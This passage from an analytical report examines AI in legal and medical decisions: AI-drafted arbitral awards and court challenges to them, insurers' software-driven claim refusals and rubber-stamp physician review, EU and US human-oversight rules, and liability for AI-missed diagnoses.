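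As for public acceptance, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey conducted with the research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Use may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The survey also covered professionals who sell arbitration, and other people's acceptance matters more.

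### When the alternative is no hearing

These arguments compare an AI with a human judge, but many people with small claims get neither. Suppose that the plasterer has a 60% chance of recovering his $10,000 and that arbitration would cost him $7,000, which he would not get back. He would recover $6,000 on average, so the claim would not be worth bringing. If the AI cut the cost by 40%, to $4,200, it would be. His choice is between a decision drafted by an AI and writing off the debt. Refusing the AI would not get him the dignity of a human judge, because he would not bring the claim at the full cost.

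Under the opt-in rule, however, the plasterer can use the AI arbitrator only if the builder agrees. The builder knows that the plasterer cannot afford ordinary arbitration, so refusing the cheaper AI version is his best way of keeping the money. The AI's award needs both parties' consent to be legitimate, but this requirement lets the stronger party block the arbitration. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect companies to start writing AI arbitration into contracts in advance, when neither side knows who will owe whom. That would solve the problem between two businesses of similar size, but it would be dangerous in a consumer contract, for the reason already given.

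By making claims cheaper, Garfield gives small businesses access to a court they might not have used. Some of the people they pursue will owe the money, but others will receive a convincing letter about a debt they don't owe and pay it because they can't afford advice. A fair test of access to justice would count both groups. A similar tool for answering claims would probably help debtors more than having a solicitor's name at the bottom of the letter.

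The shortage is worst in public courts, and some of them are already trying AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a Los Angeles County pilot of an AI clerk for judges, made by the company Learned Hand, and active pilots in at least nine other states. McCormack has said that courts "will always and should always have humans in the loop", but that doesn't settle how much a judge with hundreds of small cases would read before signing.

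### Challenges to awards

If the losing party in an arbitration can show that an AI made the decision, a court may refuse to uphold it. The first American attempt failed before the court considered that question. LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* describes his evidence. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and had said that he wanted to finish before a trip. He had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing, and the award stated facts that were not in the record.

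LaPaglia also asked ChatGPT whether an AI had written the award and got the answer that one probably had. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, called the claim "iffy" partly for that reason. ChatGPT's answers in *Mata* had also wrongly confirmed that invented cases were real, and its answer about the award is no more reliable. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the sum in dispute was too small for a federal court.

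A Canadian court annulled an arbitral award on 22 April 2026, in what Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported case of its kind. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the dispute, in which a care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from Quebec's health authority nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because it missed the contract's 90-day deadline. All the cases and scholarly works he cited for his reasoning were invented. The Quebec Superior Court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have him decide personally, and that he had in effect handed his decision to the AI by relying on these sources without checking them. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

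Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court agreed with the arbitrator that the 90-day deadline was valid. The annulment therefore protects the parties' right to the decision-maker they picked, not the accuracy of the decision. Wolters Kluwer's commentary adds that the parties could reasonably have believed that real authorities might have led the arbitrator to a different conclusion, though the new arbitrator may well reach the same result.

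The ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI. An award would survive if the arbitrator had verified the sources, or if the false ones had been minor. The AAA's process is also less open to challenge, because the parties have agreed to let an AI draft the award. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect challenges to focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. Independent judgment would be hard to prove or disprove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anybody could detect too much reliance on AI when no invented citation reveals it. A log of what the arbitrator read and changed would help, and it would also provide the revision rate. However, arbitrators may object to exposing how they reached a decision.

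American courts may be less willing to intervene than the one in Quebec. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, they can cancel an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and they generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to cancel an award. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University noted that the Act requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate according to their terms, which might include an agreement to use a machine. She still thought an award questionable if no human had signed off on it. No reported case has settled the point.

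#### California's ban on delegation

California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The AAA opposed the bill. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier version that arbitrations based in California could not use the AAA's tool.

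The final text is less clear because the legislature dropped a ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision. That ban would easily have covered the AAA's draft awards. Whether the remaining text covers them depends on whether identifying and analysing the key issues is part of deciding a case. The AAA says that its arbitrator always decides, but an arbitrator who receives a list of issues, an analysis of each and a finished draft has had much of the thinking done for her. A court could reasonably call that delegation. The section sets no penalty for arbitrators, so the question will probably come up when a losing party challenges an award.

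The law is less strict with judges. An earlier version would have required them to disclose any use of AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The final version only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard, under which judges should consider disclosure. In California, two contractors may therefore be unable to have an AI draft their award even if both want it, while a litigant, who can't choose her judge, may never learn that an AI worked on her case. The ban for arbitrators may not last. Before the law passed, Horton warned that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's basic features.

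## Insurers' refusals of care and laws that require a human decision

American health insurers refuse millions of requests a year, many because they judge the treatment medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review each such refusal, so the work is at most semi-automated. In 2023, however, journalists reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal that software had prepared. Courts and legislatures have since had to define what counts as a human decision. Some of their rules would make it easier than others to catch a doctor who signs refusals without reading them.

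### Refusals signed in batches

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain because he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer, had signed the refusal letter. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated with The Capitol Forum and found that she had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

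Cigna's PXDX system lists the diagnoses for which the company will pay for each test or treatment. When a claim doesn't match the list, software marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way. At 1.2 seconds each, the refusals took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told the reporters that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

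Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. According to the company, PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and its reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Van Terheyden did receive care before the review, but a patient who has had to pay for one test may hesitate before having another. Cigna (2025) has also denied in court that PXDX is an "algorithm". PXDX is much simpler than the AI systems that read mammograms, but a doctor's review of software output can be nominal whatever kind of software produced it.

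Cigna's planning suggests why the reviews were so short. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, reviewing these claims properly would have cost Cigna more than the refusals saved.

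More time alone would not have helped van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. Few patients persist that long, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PXDX refusal.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

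UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a tool that predicts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

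The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others to estimate the length of stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it in place of doctors to end coverage under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* also cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's projection, which is less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave staff little room to disagree with the tool.

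UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. According to the memorandum, a coordinator who is unsure whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's own records against Medicare's criteria and doesn't rely on nH Predict. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson calls the tool "a guide" to the help a patient will need.

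Even on this account, nH Predict has some influence over refusals. Coordinators use it to help set the date when they review whether a patient still needs to stay, and a patient reviewed earlier can lose coverage earlier, even if the physician judges the case independently.

#### What the figures show

The 90% error rate that many reports give for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of patients who appealed won. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If UnitedHealth refused 100,000 patients, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may win with documents the first reviewer didn't have.

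Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are more informative because more patients appealed. According to Potter, these insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Nearly one refusal in ten was therefore reversed, and the share that were wrong is probably higher. ProPublica reports a similar success rate at Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about a fifth of refusals.

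The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using naviHealth and the nH Predict tool. But naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when the tool was introduced, so either change could have caused the rise. If refusals rose just as much at rehabilitation hospitals, where naviHealth reviews stays without nH Predict, the tool was probably not the main cause. However, the court denied the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies and practices at those hospitals because the tool was not used there.

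#### Where the case stands

Federal Medicare law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The judge let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, since part of the premium was for human review they didn't get.

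In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how the company's internal AI board oversaw it, but not its source code. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group (2026) denied them again in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

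### A two-second signature under each law

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home. Her doctor asks her insurer to cover two more weeks because she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. Software compares her with past patients and marks the request for refusal. Two seconds later, a licensed physician who works for the insurer signs the refusal without opening the woman's record, although she had the authority to approve the request.

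| Law | What it requires | Is the signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (2024) | A competent clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent judgment | No |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | No automated system makes the refusal "wholly or partly" | No |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (2025) | AI is not the "sole basis" of the refusal | Probably not |
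| EU data protection law, Article 22 | The decision is not based "solely" on automated processing, unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Possibly |

#### American state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, keeps an existing rule that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. It adds that this person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or base its output only on group data. Insurers can still use AI to assist the reviewer, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

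A federal court has applied the older California rule to Cigna. The company argued that its doctors reviewed PXDX claims and could approve or refuse them. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" does not meet a plan's promise of a decision by a medical director. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm. At this early stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he ruled on what the plan requires without deciding what Cigna did.

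The other state laws differ in ways that would matter in court. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the physician's signature, or her glance at the diagnosis, was a second basis for the refusal. Arizona's wording makes this argument harder because it requires the physician to review the case herself. Texas's law may be too strict. If a physician reads the whole record and gives some weight to the software's estimate, a court could find that the software partly made the refusal, although most regulators want this kind of semi-automation.

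None of these laws stops an insurer from approving care automatically, so an insurer can let software approve the clear cases and send the rest to a physician. This is sensible, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong refusal can harm the patient.

State laws also leave out many patients. Lokken's insurance came under federal Medicare rules, which override most state law. Federal law also keeps states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that SB 1120 matches federal guidance for Medicare Advantage. Under that guidance, a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage.

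Patients covered by a suitable law must still find out how the insurer made its decision. The woman with the broken hip would receive a letter with a physician's name on it, but the letter would not reveal that the physician had spent only two seconds on her case. Three of the six plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost their claims about PXDX because a company doctor stated that their refusals had not gone through it, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

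#### Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Baum and Laux read this as allowing an insurer to avoid the rule by having a person approve automated decisions without reviewing them. European data protection authorities disagree, and say in their guidelines that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be involved in more than a token way.

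In *SCHUFA*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, a bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been accountable for the automated step, because the bank could say that a person had made its decision and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

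The same reasoning would probably cover the two-second refusal, because the physician relied only on the software's output. But the test measures how much influence the output has, so it could also cover a physician who studies every record and agrees with a very accurate system 98% of the time, and a court would need to know why she agreed.

Article 22 also has exceptions that let a company automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where an exception applies, the woman would have to ask for the human review that California gives her automatically.

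#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

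None of this requires a person to approve every decision. The Act imposes that requirement only on certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match. The insurer could therefore argue that it complied by showing that its software has an override button and that the physician took a course on automation bias. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee anything effectively in two seconds, but would have to base that argument on the word "effectively".

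Article 14 may not cover the refusal, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include a private insurer's decision on a claim. The list does include decisions by public authorities on benefits and health services, and the pricing and risk assessment of private health insurance. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

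### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these policies have two faults. The first is that people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. They defer to an algorithm's wrong advice and override its correct advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fixes this. The second is that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, since an agency can answer any complaint about it by saying that a human makes the final decision.

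Cigna is a private company, but its case is a good example of the second fault. A former official who helped devise PXDX thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and the company's lawyers approved it. Under state rules on medical review, PXDX would have been much harder to defend without the doctors' signatures. The signatures also made refusals look like medical opinions when nobody had considered the cases.

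Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that evidence before the agency was allowed to go ahead. Under such a rule, an insurer would have to test whether its physicians catch wrong refusals before relying on them to do so.

Green's argument is open to several objections. Human review can still prevent a lot of harm, even if it is as imperfect as the experiments on automation bias show. In Michigan's search for benefit fraud, findings that involved a human reviewer were wrong less than half as often as those without one. Requirements for a human decision also give patients something to enforce. The main surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on a promise that clinicians would decide, and without it the plaintiffs might have had no case. Finally, a legislature that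 repealed its oversight rules might never replace them with the stricter system Green prefers.

These replies are good reasons to keep the rules, but they aren't evidence that the rules work as written. A state could keep requiring a human decision and also meet Green's demand for evidence by requiring proof that the humans catch errors.

### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price think lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They call one cause the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists encourage people to assume that combining a human and a machine will give the strengths of both, but the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to say which role the human has and then provide what that role requires.

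The physician who signs each refusal in two seconds performs nearly all of the nine roles badly. She can't correct errors because she hasn't seen the record. She does nothing to protect the patient's dignity, since nobody has considered the patient as an individual. She can't explain the refusal beyond repeating what the software produced. If the software failed, she could take over in theory, but 60,000 cases a month would quickly overwhelm her. Her signature does make someone formally accountable.

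One of these roles, called friction, is to slow a system down, and it may be the most useful here. If an insurer had to spend $200 reviewing each refusal of a $135 test, it would refuse only when it expected to save more than $200, even if the reviewers were bad at finding mistakes. This would best protect patients with small claims. It would do much less for someone like Lokken, because months in a nursing home cost far more than any review. For large claims, the reviewer has to be able to correct errors.

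### Who takes the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that when a machine learns its behaviour from data, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to hold any of them responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the opposite problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened.

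One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed when it was actually stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had made mistakes but had misleading information from a badly designed panel.

Cigna's medical directors differ from those operators because they knew they weren't reading the files, just as the lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* knew he hadn't looked up the cases. A professional who signs a decision she hasn't examined deserves some blame, even if her employer expects it. But the directors didn't write the list, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had handled. If a medical board punished one director and left the system alone, Cigna could replace her and refuse as many claims as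 before.

The responsibility gap is small here too. Perhaps nobody at UnitedHealth could have predicted that nH Predict would give a particular patient 17 days, but people there chose to buy the tool, decided how to use it and set the targets. The plaintiffs in both cases have sued the companies instead of the doctors, which places responsibility on those who had most of the control. Negligence law determines whether a doctor or a company must compensate a patient for a wrong decision.

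### Measuring real review

A regulator can check whether review is real by first looking at how long reviewers spend on each case, which the software already records. Very short times prove that nobody read the file, but a reviewer can also leave a case open without reading it, so long times prove little. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to fake. Caseloads can also reveal a problem in advance. If each of naviHealth's 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays referred one case a day, its 122 physicians would have about 40 minutes for each case. At five referrals a day per coordinator, they would have under eight minutes, and they also have other work.

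Authority is harder to measure because it depends on what happens to people who disagree with the software. A physician may be formally free to overrule it but know that her bonus depends on matching it. Records of pay, targets and discipline can show this kind of pressure, which is why the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over such documents for coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017.

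The override rate is the share of the software's proposed refusals that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate but, like the revision rate for AI-drafted awards, means little without the software's error rate. An insurer can estimate that error rate with seeded test cases. It takes requests that independent physicians agree it should approve, marks them for refusal and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer signs one of these refusals, the system stops the letter before it goes out. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff are watching.

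Suppose that a reviewer overrides a share *r* of real proposed refusals and catches a share *c* of the seeded errors. If she rarely overrides a correct refusal, and the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, then the software is wrong in about *r*/*c* of its proposed refusals. The share that are wrong and still get past her is

*r*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

If a reviewer correctly overrides 2% of proposed refusals, and this catches 40% of the wrong ones, then about 500 of every 10,000 proposed refusals (5%) are wrong. She stops 200 of these and signs the other 300 (3%), which reach patients.

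Seeded cases also make errors less rare and can give reviewers prompt feedback, which may keep them more alert. The cases have to be realistic, and an insurer that writes its own has a reason to make them easy, so it would be safer for the regulator or an outside body to write them. With 50 seeded cases per reviewer, the margin of error on a 40% catch rate is about 14 percentage points either way, so a small insurer would have to pool its reviewers' results.

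Regulators should also have independent physicians re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. This would replace guesswork with an estimate of how many of the 99,800 patients who did not appeal were wrongly refused. If the physicians found 100 of 1,000 such refusals to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. These checks would also catch insurers whose reviewers take their time and open every document but still refuse care they should approve, as the second Cigna doctor did with van Terheyden's blood test.

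## Who is liable for a missed diagnosis

A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis usually has to sue to get compensation. In the United States, he is more likely to win against the doctor or the hospital than against the company that made the diagnostic software, especially if a doctor made the final decision. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make it easier to win against the company.

### A missed brain bleed

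Imagine that a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness on his right side. He may have a clot or a bleed in his brain. A drug that dissolves clots would help with a clot but make a bleed worse. A CT scan shows a small bleed, but the report lists none. The emergency doctor gives him the drug, the bleeding spreads, and he never regains the use of his right arm.

If the patient sues the radiologist for negligence, he must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that her mistake caused his injury. Nobody is likely to dispute the duty. The standard of care is harder, because competent radiologists miss some small bleeds, so he needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen his. Causation is fairly simple here because the drug he was given made the bleed worse. If he had not been given the drug,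 the defence could argue that the bleed would have disabled him even if she had seen it.

A patient must prove the same three things in the United States and Germany, but different people judge the case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that an American jury of laypeople usually chooses between experts each side has hired, while a German court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

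A hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be liable for its own negligence, such as failing to update its software. Many American radiologists work for outside companies, so patients tend to sue several parties at once. Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* describes a Georgia woman's claim against a hospital, an emergency doctor and two remote radiology companies.

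### Suing a software maker in America

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examines how such claims fare when the product is software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries, some from outside medicine. Few involved AI, and the courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

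The patient with the brain bleed would face several obstacles. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not a physical object. Most states also require him to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. He must show how and why the software missed the bleed, which is very difficult with an AI whose workings even experts can't easily inspect. Finally, federal law blocks state injury claims over some medical devices that the FDA has reviewed, mainly those that went through its strictest approval process. Most imaging AI has not gone through that process.

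In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which Alabama's Supreme Court decided in 2023, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the basis that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence agreement left the final decision to doctors. Other courts have been more willing to let claims against developers proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a court allowed a claim to proceed that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

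Courts may be growing less reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design. This was an early ruling outside medicine, and plaintiffs must still identify a specific defect.

### The new European directive

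The EU has no common malpractice law, so a patient who sues a doctor or hospital relies on national rules. It has common rules on defective products, and a new Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 one. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, even if it runs in the cloud. Older products stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

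Under the directive, the patient must prove that the software was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to him, so a licence like the one in *Sampson* would not protect it. A radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

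Proving a defect may still be hard. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the maker states that its AI finds 95% of brain bleeds, tests confirm this, and the patient's bleed was among the other 5%. Courts could treat every miss as a defect, which would in effect make the maker insure every patient against a wrong answer. They could also decide that misses within the stated rate are not defects, in which case the directive would help this patient only if the AI performed worse than stated, perhaps for people like him. Courts will have to choose one of these positions or one in between.

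The AI Liability Directive, a second law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped patients who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who claims that a hospital used its AI carelessly must therefore rely on national rules of proof.

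England is outside the EU and still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants AI tools to count as products under that Act, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. For now, English patients will probably sue the health service. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, said in September 2026 that such claims are "far more likely" than claims against developers. It added that no case law had yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI.

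English courts will probably start from the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises an expert legal statement that the test still applies when doctors use AI. NHS trusts also have a duty of care they cannot delegate, so a trust could not escape liability by arguing that it had left a scan to a machine.

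### Four versions of the same mistake

The patient's best claim depends on what the AI did and who relied on it. Whichever claim he brings, he must also prove that the mistake caused his injury.

| What happened | Main defendants | Ground | What he must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it | Radiologist, her employer | Negligence | A competent radiologist would not have dismissed the flag |
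| The AI missed the bleed and the radiologist agreed | Radiologist, her employer | Negligence | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed |
| | Maker | Product liability | The software was defective |
| Nobody used the available AI | Radiologist, hospital | Negligence | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed anyway, or would have used the AI, which would have found it |
| The AI read the scan alone | Hospital | Negligence | The hospital was careless in choosing, using or monitoring the AI |
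| | Maker | Product liability | The software was defective |

The defendants are much the same in the United States and the EU. The main difference is that the claim against the maker is stronger in the EU.

#### The radiologist overruled the AI

The AI's flag gives the patient written evidence that the radiologist dismissed a warning about the bleed. The patient has little chance against the software's maker, since the software was right. He could argue that it produced so many false alarms that radiologists had stopped taking it seriously, but he would have to show that this made the design defective.

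In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked mock jurors to consider a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed.

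*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants and a similar brain-bleed case. The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist missed it, but she looked at the scan once in one version of the case and twice in the other. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed her if she had looked once, and 53% if she had looked twice. The second look did not help the patient, because she still missed the bleed, but it apparently persuaded some participants that she had been careful.

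These percentages don't measure the chance of losing a real case, because real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the evidence, and many claims never reach a jury. The comparison between groups is still useful, because participants judged the same missed bleed more harshly when an AI had found it.

Jurors also see only the cases in which the doctor was wrong. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 emergency scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95 of the others, so 68% of its flags are false. A radiologist who rejects all 95 false flags and two of the correct ones is right 95 times out of 97. The two patients whose bleeds she dismissed can sue, and each jury will hear that she overruled a correct flag. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are wrong gives them a fairer picture, and Bernstein's participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate.

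#### The radiologist agreed with the AI

If the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist can argue that two readers found nothing. This is a weak legal defence, because her duty is to examine the scan herself. The doctors in *Sampson* faced a trial for accepting a wrong "normal" result. The argument may still help her with a jury. In Bernstein's experiment, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

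The patient could also sue the maker. European law would help him most here, because neither a licence nor the radiologist's carelessness would reduce what the maker owed him for a defect.

He might also argue that the maker should have expected the radiologist to rely on the AI, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment apparently did. The EU directive requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. If makers know that an all-clear leads doctors to search less, an instruction to "review every image independently" may not be enough to make the product safe. No court has yet decided this question.

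#### Nobody used the AI

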